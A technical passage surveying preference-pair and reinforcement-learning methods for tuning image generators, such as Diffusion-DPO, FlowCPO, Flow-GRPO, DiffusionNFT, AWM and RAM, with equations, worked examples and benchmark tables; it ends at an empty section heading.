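*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) scored several tuned versions of SDXL on the same prompts. The original model's average ImageReward score was 0.60. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone raised it to 0.70, while Diffusion-DPO, which also uses the rejected images, raised it to 0.95, so the rejected images added a good deal for SDXL. The paper's own method, which changes the divergence being minimised, reached 1.04. A separate aesthetic score rose only from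 5.76 to 5.79 under Diffusion-DPO.

For the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found that fine-tuning on the preferred images did about as well as the paper's own preference method. The paper partly attributes this to the Pick-a-Pic images, which came from other generators and were much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's output but worse than SDXL's. Fine-tuning on the preferred images therefore does very little for a strong model, though it helps a weak one a lot.

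### When both images get worse

The loss depends only on the difference between the two brackets, which allows a serious fault. Suppose that both models start with an error of 0.100 on each image of a pair, and that $s = 500$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training, the error on the preferred image has risen to 0.102 and that on the rejected image to 0.110. Then

$$m = 0.002 - 0.010 = -0.008, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(500\times 0.008) = -\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018 .$$

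The loss has fallen by 97%, although the model now predicts both images less well. It would have fallen by the same amount if the error on the preferred image had dropped to 0.092 and the error on the other image had stayed the same. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so logging the two errors separately is worthwhile.

The preferred image can get worse because the two images share a prompt and often look alike. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two errors. A small training step of size $h$ changes the preferred image's error by about

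$$-h\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected image's gradient is larger, the bracketed term is negative, so the preferred image's error rises.

When Lee, Millon and colleagues trained Krea 2 on several different mixtures of preference data, the model became less likely to generate either image in a pair, at different rates. They call this policy divergence. They point out that it would be welcome if both images were worse than what the model already makes, but many preference sets don't meet that condition. As training went on, the model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, and high-frequency artefacts appeared in its images. Their variant of DPO, called STPO, changes the formula and adds an auxiliary loss to reduce the drift.

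Language models have the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO can drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero.

Several remedies limit the push away from the rejected image. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies Diffusion-DPO to recorded trajectories instead of pictures, caps the rejected sample's contribution and penalises any increase beyond the cap. Together with regular updates to the reference model, this made training much more stable. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) modifies Diffusion-DPO and two related losses by adding a safeguard based on the geometry of the updates. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores rose, and aesthetic scores held steady or improved slightly. The simplest remedy to try first is probably to add the ordinary flow-matching loss on the preferred image, which directly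 penalises a rise in the model's error on that image.

### FlowCPO: matching the rejected images

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) change the treatment of rejected images more thoroughly in *FlowCPO*, which treats preferred and rejected images as two target distributions and trains the model to match both. For comparison, they examine a simplified form of DPO for flow models, which subtracts the rejected image's error from the preferred image's error. This loss has no lower bound because the rejected image's error can grow indefinitely.

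FlowCPO adds two errors instead. It keeps a slowly moving average of the network, $v_{\text{old}}$, and builds two mixtures from it:

$$\mu = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad \nu = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta .$$

Training fits $\mu$ to the preferred images and $\nu$ to the rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \big\|\mu(x_t^w) - u^w\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\nu(x_t^l) - u^l\big\|^2,$$

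where $u^w$ and $u^l$ are the correct velocities. Since $v_\theta$ enters $\nu$ with a minus sign, a better fit of $\nu$ to a rejected image moves the generator away from that image. But the move has an end point. The second term reaches zero at

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{v_{\text{old}} - u^l}{b},$$

and going further raises the loss again.

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in two settings. In one, a frozen copy of the model made the pairs, with prompts from the same sources as the benchmarks and a separate tuned model for each skill. In the other, they trained one model on Open Image Preferences, a public set of images from other generators. These are the scores at a guidance scale of 3.0, with $b = 0.5$ for FlowCPO:

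| | GenEval, own pairs | Text accuracy, own pairs | GenEval, public pairs | Text accuracy, public pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

With the model's own images, FlowDPO and FlowCPO, which also use the rejected images, both beat training on the preferred images alone. With public images, FlowDPO hardly improved on the original model and did worse than training on the preferred images alone. FlowCPO had the highest GenEval score in this setting, but scored lower than preferred-only training on several preference metrics. The two settings also differ in their prompts and in the number of tuned models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the images.

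Han and colleagues also trained on GenEval pairs alone and varied the weight of the rejected images in the simplified, subtracting loss. With a weight of 0, GenEval reached 0.72 and ImageReward 1.03. A weight of 0.1 raised these to 0.77 and 1.07, but a weight of 1 lowered GenEval to 0.70 and ImageReward to −0.28. With the same weight of 1, FlowCPO reached 0.84 on GenEval and 1.01 on ImageReward. At a weight of 10, both losses diverged. A bounded loss therefore widens the range of safe weights, but the weight still needs tuning.

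### Old pairs or the model's own

Public preference pairs are free and available immediately, but they show other generators' mistakes. If the model being tuned never draws smeared faces, it learns little from a pair whose rejected image has them. Pairs generated by the current model show its own faults, and both images are ones it can already produce.

Krea's team trains on new preference pairs in two rounds. In the first, a large automatic pipeline produces pairs in the style of delta learning, which uses the difference in quality between two samples even if neither is excellent. Most of these synthetic pairs include at least one image from the model being trained. The second round uses only the in-house annotators' choices, for calibration. This order makes sense because automatic pairs can correct common faults in bulk, leaving the expensive human judgments for the faults that remain.

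The model's own pairs also go out of date as it improves. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore draw each new batch of pairs from the latest version of the model. Their loss anchors training to a weighted mixture of the original reference model and that latest version. They derive it from a game between two copies of the model, partly because people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can express. In practice they still train with a logistic loss on pairs, so the new images and the changing anchor may matter more than the theory. They report better results than existing preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The method requires people or software to label new images throughout training.

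### Keeping the starting noise

A developer who generates preference pairs can also save the noise that each image started from. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise to correct one of Diffusion-DPO's approximations. Diffusion-DPO mixes a finished image with fresh random noise, so the mixture usually lies off the path that produced the image. Because flow models follow nearly straight paths, mixing the image with its own starting noise gives a point close to that path.

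The only other change to the loss is in its strength. The team multiplies $\beta$ by $2\sigma(\delta r)-1$, where $\delta r$ is the gap between the two images' rewards, so that near-ties count for less at the start of training. It also gradually halves $\beta$ between steps 1,000 and 2,000, because a fixed penalty increasingly pulls the model back towards the reference model.

For the data, the team took 20,000 user prompts, generated two images for each with the model to be tuned, and labelled the pairs with HPSv2.1, a preference scorer. Its method beat Diffusion-DPO with much less training:

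| | GenEval: original | GenEval: Diffusion-DPO | GenEval: saved noise | GPU-hours: Diffusion-DPO | GPU-hours: saved noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 249.6 | 20.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 422.4 | 35.2 |

On FLUX.1-dev, the saved noise alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 30.84 to 31.08, and the changing strength alone raised it to 30.96. Using both raised it to 31.71, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

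The new method beat Diffusion-DPO on FLUX.1-dev in 84.6% of cases on one prompt set when scored with HPSv2.1, but HPSv2.1 was also used to label the training data, so this figure needs some caution. With ImageReward, which was not used for labelling, the win rate was 57.6%. Ten people also judged 20 pairs each, and the method won 56% on overall preference, 72% on visual appeal and 52% on prompt adherence. With 200 judgments, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so only the result for visual appeal is clearly above an even split.

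A team that generates its own pairs should save the noise, which takes almost no effort. For public datasets that store only the images, *InPO* (2025) estimates the missing noise by running the sampler backwards from the finished image.

### Labels on single images

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one image and never show users a second. Diffusion-KTO, from 2024, can learn from such labels. With $w = 1$ for a liked image and $w = -1$ for a disliked one, its loss is

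$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\,\sigma\Big(w\,\big[\,s\,(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - e_\theta(x)) - z_0\,\big]\Big).$$

The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference on average, so a liked image must improve more than the typical image to count as a success. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so an image that already scores very high or very low under the model has little further effect.

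The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Diffusion-KTO outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and an implementation of Diffusion-DPO. The single-image labels that Diffusion-KTO uses are also easier to collect than preference pairs. However, a user may dislike an image because of the prompt's subject, whereas both images in a pair have the same subject.

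### Text pairs instead of image pairs

To improve prompt adherence, a developer can keep the image fixed and compare captions. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, start with an image and an accurate caption, then have a language model write a false caption. The false caption may change the objects, their number ("three trees" to "five trees"), material, style or arrangement, or the setting, such as the weather or time of day. The method uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with the roles of image and caption swapped, which trains the model to predict the image better with the true caption than with the false one, relative to the reference model.

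The team first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection of a million captioned images, then trained it in this way on the same collection. The team reports better prompt adherence and higher preference scores than the ordinary versions of DPO and KTO. The gain in adherence is expected. The preference scores are harder to interpret, because comparing two captions for one image gives the model no information about whether the image is attractive, and the initial fine-tuning on good images could also have raised the scores.

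A user may also type the false caption as a prompt. Training too hard on these pairs could make the model worse at drawing what that caption describes, such as five trees, by the same mechanism that makes both images of a pair worse. A test set should therefore include the false captions as prompts.

### Real photographs against damaged copies

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that the preferred image in a public pair often has visible faults, so the model learns to prefer the less bad of two flawed pictures. They use professional photographs, rather than generated images, as the preferred images. To make the rejected copy of each photograph, one network finds the most eye-catching region and an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, repaints it according to the prompt. The repainted region usually looks worse, and the team discards pairs in which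 the damage is too slight.

The two images in each pair are identical outside the repainted region. When both get the same noise, the model's errors outside that region largely cancel in the loss, so training concentrates on the damaged part. This is more precise than labeling a whole image as bad because of one badly drawn hand.

Both images may be unlike anything the model generates, which could make DPO unstable. The team therefore first moves the model towards the photographs by contrasting them with its own output, then applies Diffusion-DPO. With just 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium reached automatic scores comparable to those of ordinary preference methods. The procedure also improved models that had already undergone preference tuning.

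The team kept only photographs with above-average colourfulness, which could teach the model to favour vivid colours. The damage also reflects the mistakes Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes, so for training a newer generator, repainting the region with that generator would probably make more useful pairs.

### When preference pairs are enough

Preference training can be the last stage when the aim is to change the model's aesthetics moderately or remove a recurring fault from its own samples. Lu and colleagues' two runs took about 2.6 and 4.4 hours on eight GPUs. A small team can manage runs of this size and repeat them with new pairs after looking at the results. The method also needs no system for generating and scoring images while it runs.

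If new rounds of generating and labelling images keep bringing large gains, reinforcement learning can do the same work more systematically. It also suits goals that a program or a VLM can check, such as spelling and counts, because these checks can score new images throughout training.

When GRPO follows, preference training serves as preparation, as it does for Krea 2. GRPO can learn a skill only if some of the images in a group show it. For example, raising the rate at which the model spells a difficult word correctly from 1% to 5% raises the chance of at least one success among 24 images from 21% to 71%. But this preparation isn't always necessary, since StepFun took NextStep-1.1 straight from pretraining to GRPO. A developer who does include it should start GRPO from a checkpoint saved before the model's error on the preferred images begins to rise, even if the preference loss is still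 falling.

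## Algorithms that train on a reward

Reinforcement learning scores new images throughout training, so it needs a rule for turning each score into a change in the generator's weights. This is difficult because the reward is a single number for a finished image, which the generator made in tens of passes. One approach differentiates the reward back through the sampling steps. Another treats each step as a random choice and raises the probability of the choices that led to good images. More recent methods ignore the sampling steps, add fresh noise to the finished images and train on them with a reweighted pretraining loss.

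### Differentiating the reward

A learned reward model is itself a neural network, so software can calculate how its score would change with each value in the image. The chain rule then carries this gradient back to the generator's weights. Number the sampler's states from $x_{(N)}$, pure noise, down to $x_{(0)}$, the finished latent, with $x_{(k-1)} = x_{(k)} - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_{(k)})$. The gradient is

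$$\nabla_\theta r = -\Delta \sum_{k=1}^{N} (\nabla_{x} r)^{\top} J_1 J_2\cdots J_{k-1}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_{(k)})}{\partial\theta}, \qquad J_j = I - \Delta\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_{(j)})}{\partial x}.$$

Each matrix $J_j$ describes how a small change in one state carries over to the next.

This approach learns fast because the gradient contains much more information than the score. For a 1024-pixel image in Qwen-Image-2.0's latent space, the gradient gives a direction of improvement for each of about 262,000 numbers. An algorithm that uses only the score gets a single number, such as 3.7, and has to compare the image with others to determine what raised or lowered it.

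Memory is the main constraint, because the computer has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every pass it differentiates, as well as those of the image decoder and the reward model. Long chains are also unstable. If each $J_j$ stretches the same direction by 10%, the gradient along that direction grows 45-fold over forty steps.

ReFL (released with the ImageReward scorer), DRaFT and AlignProp made the approach known in 2023. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as differentiating through all or part of the sampling chain, trading memory against stability. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach highly effective but says that memory and exploding gradients restrict it to the final low-noise steps. Those steps settle texture and fine detail, so a reward gradient that reaches only them can do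 little to correct an image that shows three tigers when the prompt asked for four.

The reward also has to be differentiable, which rules out many useful checks. An object detector's count and a spelling distance are both whole numbers, so their gradients are zero except where the value jumps. A VLM that writes out its reasoning before scoring doesn't work either, because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of each word.

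Training with reward gradients probably also makes a scorer's mistakes easier to exploit. The gradients point towards whatever change raises the score most, including patterns that people would not notice or would dislike. An algorithm that uses only scores can reinforce a mistake only after the generator produces an image that triggers it. This argument is based on how the methods work, and testing it would require training the same generator on the same scorer with each method and having people judge the images at equal reward.

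Newer methods still use reward gradients. Adjoint Matching, a successor that Bergmeister and colleagues build on, uses them to aim at the exact optimum of reward minus distance. Two projects from 2026, Meta Flow Maps and Diamond Maps, apply them to generators that need only a few steps, which should make the memory and stability problems much milder.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

DDPO and DPOK, also from 2023, need only the score. They describe generation as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy latent, and the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner latent. The reward arrives once, when the image is finished. If the sampler chooses each next latent at random with a known probability, the gradient of the expected reward is

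$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\,|\,x_t,c)\Big].$$

Each update makes the steps that led to an image more likely, in proportion to the image's reward. The reward only scales the update, so it can come from a detector, a spelling check or a person. DPOK adds a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Subtracting any constant from the rewards for a prompt leaves this expected gradient unchanged but can make the estimate much less noisy. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict the reward a state will lead to (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*). GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of a group of images for the same prompt.

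The diffusion models of 2023 suited this scheme because their standard samplers already added noise at each step. Ordinary flow sampling adds no noise, so it always moves from a given $x_t$ to the same next point. After a small change to the weights, it moves to a slightly different point and would never produce the old one, so comparing the old and new probabilities of a step is meaningless.

### Flow-GRPO: adding noise at each step

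Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that gives the same distribution of latents at every timestep. In this report's notation, a step from $t$ to $t-\Delta$ is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;z, \qquad \mu_\theta = x_t - \Delta\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big],$$

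where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength.

The last bracket is the network's estimate of the noise in the current latent, since substituting $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and the correct velocity $\epsilon-x_0$ turns it into $\epsilon$. The sampler removes a little more of this noise than usual, which lowers the noise variance by about $\sigma_t^2\Delta$, and then adds fresh noise with variance exactly $\sigma_t^2\Delta$, so the total amount of noise stays on schedule.

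Each step now has an ordinary Gaussian probability:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\,|\,x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} + \text{const}.$$

Once a group of $G$ images is finished and scored, GRPO computes an advantage for each image $i$ and a probability ratio for each of its steps:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-\Delta}\,|\,x^i_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-\Delta}\,|\,x^i_t,c)}.$$

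Here $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from the version of the model that made the images. The loss over $T$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\Big) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient for one step is $A_i\, z\cdot\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta/(\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta})$, up to the averaging factor. If an image scored above its group's average, the update shifts the centre of each step towards where the random noise pushed the latent. If it scored below, the update shifts the centre the other way. The algorithm averages these shifts over many images.

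### One group, worked through

Suppose four images for one prompt score 3.1, 3.5, 3.9 and 4.3. The mean is 3.7, and the squared deviations are 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. Their average is 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.447. The advantages are

$$\frac{-0.6}{0.447},\;\frac{-0.2}{0.447},\;\frac{0.2}{0.447},\;\frac{0.6}{0.447} \;\approx\; -1.34,\; -0.45,\; 0.45,\; 1.34 .$$

The image that scored 3.5 has a negative advantage even if 3.5 is a respectable score, because the group did better on average.

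If $\delta = 0.2$ and an update raises the ratio for one step of the best image to 1.1, that step's term in the loss is $1.1\times1.34$, and further updates can still raise it. At a ratio of 1.3, clipping replaces the ratio with 1.2, so the term no longer depends on the weights and adds nothing to the gradient. For the worst image, the term stops affecting the gradient once the ratio falls below 0.8. If that image's ratio has risen to 1.3 instead, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient still lowers the ratio. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch of images can move the model, but updates can still reverse a change in the wrong direction.

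Dividing by the group's own standard deviation can amplify noise in the scorer. Four nearly identical images with scores of 3.694, 3.698, 3.702 and 3.706 get exactly the same advantages as the group above, although their differences may be only noise. Several later methods divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that is 0.4, the advantages for the near-identical group shrink to between −0.015 and 0.015, and the group has almost no influence on training.

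### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, on one reward at a time. For counting, the reward was $1-|N_{\text{made}}-N_{\text{asked}}|/N_{\text{asked}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of the requested four earned 0.75. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Text accuracy on prompts that asked for a sign with given words rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore, which measures preference, rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

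The skills carried over to some extent beyond the training data. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 0.90 on 20 kinds that it had not trained on, compared with 0.64 before tuning. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%, but counting was still unreliable outside the training range. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for placing objects in two dimensions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for texture fell slightly.

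The team also found that training images don't have to look finished. Using 10 sampling steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting to 5 steps gave no consistent further gain. The amount of added noise, set by $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, also mattered. At $a=0.1$, the images varied too little for the model to learn quickly, and $a=0.7$ worked best. Much larger values degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

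DanceGRPO, from the same month, makes flow sampling random in the same way. MixGRPO adds noise at some steps and samples the others deterministically. Zheng and colleagues say this improves efficiency, plausibly because a deterministic step has no probability ratio to train on. OP-GRPO (2026) also trains on images from older versions of the model, using the probability ratio to correct for the mismatch. This allows images, which take a lot of compute to generate, to be used more than once.

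Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every step in generating an image the same advantage. If an early step gives a dog five legs, a later one hides the fifth behind a bush, and the final image scores well, GRPO reinforces both steps. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points this out and works with chunks of steps instead of single ones.

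### Why policy gradients learn slowly

Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 training steps to reach its GenEval score. Bergmeister and colleagues measured 0.70 GPU-hours per step, which works out to over 3,500 GPU-hours to train a fairly small model on one reward.

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, trace part of this slowness to the training target. They prove that raising the Gaussian probability of a step amounts to ordinary denoising training in which the target is the next noisy latent instead of the clean image. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one varies more. For a sampler with the full amount of noise, a step from $t$ to $s$ adds

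$$\kappa(s,t) = \frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2 - s^2(1-t)^2\big)}$$

to the variance of the target for every number in the latent. Halfway through generation, the clean target has a variance of 4 per number. With a step size of 0.1 the noisy target has a variance of 7.2, and with a step size of 0.025 it has 22. The team confirmed the effect by pretraining small image models with both kinds of target. With everything else equal, the noisy targets gave consistently worse images.

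Zheng and colleagues also object that Flow-GRPO ties training to one simple random sampler, although better deterministic samplers exist. They find guidance awkward too, because the training loss then has to handle the predictions with and without the prompt together.

### Adding noise to finished images again

An algorithm can avoid these problems by keeping only the finished images and their rewards. It can then mix each image with fresh noise, as in pretraining, and use the flow-matching loss with weights that depend on the reward. It can use any sampler, doesn't need to store the sampling paths, and gets several independent training examples from each image.

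Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) is the most direct version. Write $u = \epsilon - x_0$ for the correct velocity of a noisy copy of image $i$. When each batch serves for a single update, AWM has the same gradient as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWM}} = A_i\,\|v_\theta - u\|^2 + \beta\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 ,$$

apart from a weight for the timestep. In the group above, the loss pulls the network towards the image that scored 4.3 and pushes it away from the one that scored 3.1, both with weight 1.34. As in the simplified form of DPO, the push has no natural end. The penalty and the constant supply of new images have to keep it in check.

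DiffusionNFT builds an end point into the loss. It first converts rewards to a number between 0 and 1:

$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\Big(\frac{r - \text{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\Big),$$

where the mean is over the group and $Z$ sets the scale. Then it trains two mixtures of the current network and an older copy, the same mixtures that FlowCPO later used for preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} = q\,\big\|(1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta - u\big\|^2 + (1-q)\,\big\|(1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta - u\big\|^2 .$$

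For a single noisy image, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2q-1}{b}\,(u - v_{\text{old}}).$$

With $b=1$, the best possible image ($q=1$) moves the prediction to that image's velocity. An average image ($q=0.5$) has no effect. The worst image ($q=0$) moves the prediction the same distance in the opposite direction and no further.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which learns from bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once. Training also collapsed when the older copy of the model always matched the newest weights, and was slow when the copy changed too slowly. They therefore update the copy quickly at first and more slowly later.

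*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (RAM) starts from the theory of reward minus distance. Bergmeister and colleagues use the fact that the ideal tuned model changes which finished images are likely, but not how noise turns a given image into a noisy one. This justifies adding noise exactly as in pretraining. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAM}} = \Big\| v_\theta - \text{sg}\big[v_{\text{ref}} + r\,(u - v_\theta)\big]\Big\|^2 ,$$

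where $r$ is the reward after subtracting the group's mean and rescaling, and sg means that training treats the bracket as a constant. To get this simple form the team dropped a term that would have been too noisy or too expensive to estimate, so in general the loss matches the exact optimum only for weak rewards.

The three methods are derived differently but are closely related. At the first update, when the current, old and reference networks are identical, all of them move the prediction along $u - v_\theta$, scaled by how far the image's reward lies above or below its group's average. AWM and RAM are even more similar. Differentiating the RAM loss gives $2\,[(v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}) + r(v_\theta-u)]$ times the derivative of $v_\theta$, which is AWM's gradient with $\beta=1$. The two still differ in timestep weighting, reward scale, use of guidance and reference model. RAM keeps the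 pretrained model as its reference, while AWM's published runs use a moving average of the model in training, which constrains the trained model less. A developer comparing the two should match these settings first.

### How much faster the new methods are

All three teams compared themselves with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Zheng and colleagues reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 steps and reported 3-fold to 25-fold reductions in running time across four rewards. Xue and colleagues matched Flow-GRPO's GenEval score with 16.5 times fewer GPU-hours, although a figure caption in the same paper gives an 8-fold reduction. Their PickScore run took 28 GPU-hours instead of 956. On the larger FLUX, the reduction was smaller, about 7-fold to 8.5-fold. RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best rewards in 34 to 50 times fewer steps, with about the same amount of computation per step.

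These ratios depend heavily on settings. When Bergmeister and colleagues retrained AWM with 48 prompts per step instead of 72, it reached only 0.83 on GenEval, against 0.985 in the original paper. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have tested such methods mostly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The direction of the result is convincing because three teams found large savings, but the exact ratios may not carry over to a full-size training run.

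A faster rise in reward can also come with worse images. In the RAM study, each model trained only on spelling, and the team then scored its images for unrelated prompts. The second row below is from Zheng and colleagues, who tested the same original model without guidance:

| | Guidance in the test | Text accuracy | ImageReward, other prompts | PickScore, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | yes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 22.40 |
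| Original model | no | 0.12 | −0.58 | 20.51 |
| Flow-GRPO | yes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| AWM | no | 0.97 | −0.85 | 20.56 |
| DiffusionNFT | no | 0.96 | −0.97 | 20.26 |
| RAM | yes | 0.97 | 0.44 | 21.83 |

Most of the apparent collapse in quality that Bergmeister and colleagues report for AWM and DiffusionNFT was present before tuning. They tested both models without guidance (guidance would have lowered their spelling reward), and the original model scores almost as badly without it. Compared with the original model at the same guidance setting, ImageReward fell by 0.27 for AWM, 0.39 for DiffusionNFT and 0.38 for RAM. Training on spelling alone did nothing to repair the low quality. RAM still has a practical advantage, because its users can keep guidance switched on.

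Training on several rewards can make up for the lack of guidance. Zheng and colleagues trained one model first on preference scorers and then on GenEval and spelling. Without guidance, it reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not among its training rewards. Omitting guidance also halves the number of passes needed to generate an image. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

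### Autoregressive generators

An autoregressive generator needs none of these workarounds, since GRPO can use its exact token probabilities. For an image of $T$ tokens, the ratio is

$$\rho = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(x_k\,|\,x_{<k},c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_k\,|\,x_{<k},c)} .$$

Because the ratio for a whole image is a product over its tokens, small changes to each token's probability can change it substantially. If an image has 256 tokens and an update raises the probability of each by 0.1%, the ratio is already 1.29, beyond a clipping limit of 1.2. Language-model developers often clip each token's ratio separately, which avoids this problem but ignores how the tokens' changes add up.

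Rewards for single images have another limit, whatever the generator. A scorer that sees one photograph of a dog can't tell that the generator now draws every dog in the same pose. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, therefore reward each image for its effect on the whole collection. They use a simplified form of FID, the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of a vision model:

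$$F = \|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu\|^2 + \|s_{\text{real}}-s\|^2, \qquad r_j = F_{-j} - F .$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of the features of generated images, and $F_{-j}$ is the distance computed without image $j$. If leaving the image out increases the distance, the image gets a positive reward. A single batch is too small to estimate the spread well, so training uses a running average over batches.

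They added this reward to two per-image scorers, CLIP and HPSv2, and tuned LlamaGen, a family of generators that draw one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories on request. These results are for the medium-sized model with guidance:

| | FID (lower is better) | Recall (coverage of real images) | Variety within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Per-image rewards only | 6.37 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
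| With the distribution reward | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The FID result is partly circular, since the training reward is a version of FID. Recall and variety are better evidence, and the new reward prevented a loss in both. But the reward doesn't replace the divergence penalty. FID rose to 10.14 when all the rewards were used without the penalty.

With guidance, people found the tuned model's images more realistic in 117 comparisons and the original's in 102, with 41 ties. That difference could be chance. Without guidance, they favored the tuned model 318 to 149. The clearest benefit is therefore that users can skip guidance, which halves the computation. Each run took 10 to 14 hours on four A100 GPUs.

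Applying the method to text-to-image models would take more work. ImageNet supplies real examples for every category, but free-form prompts have no such reference collection, so a developer would have to choose which real images to use.

### Choosing an algorithm

For a flow model, a re-noising method is the sensible first choice because it works with any reward, reuses most of the pretraining code and needs few enough GPU-hours to allow several attempts. Flow-GRPO has been slower, but it kept general image quality steady in the spelling test, so it remains a useful check on the result. Reward gradients are worth trying when the reward is a differentiable scorer and the goal is better texture or colour. The GPU-hours below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and LlamaGen, and larger models need more.

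| | Needs | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradients (ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp) | A differentiable reward | High memory use, which limits training to the last steps | Exploding gradients, and probably more exploitation of the scorer |
| Policy gradients for flow models (Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, MixGRPO) | Any score, and a sampler that adds noise | About 400 to 3,500 GPU-hours per reward with Flow-GRPO | Slow learning, or spoiled images if the sampler adds too much noise |
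| Re-noising (DiffusionNFT, AWM, RAM) | Any score, and finished images from any sampler | About 20 to 180 GPU-hours per reward in the AWM and RAM studies | Sudden collapse with unsuitable settings, and weak images outside the rewarded task |
| Policy gradients for autoregressive models | Any score, and token probabilities | About 40 to 56 GPU-hours for LlamaGen | Less varied images when every reward judges one image at a time |

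## Setting up a reinforcement learning run

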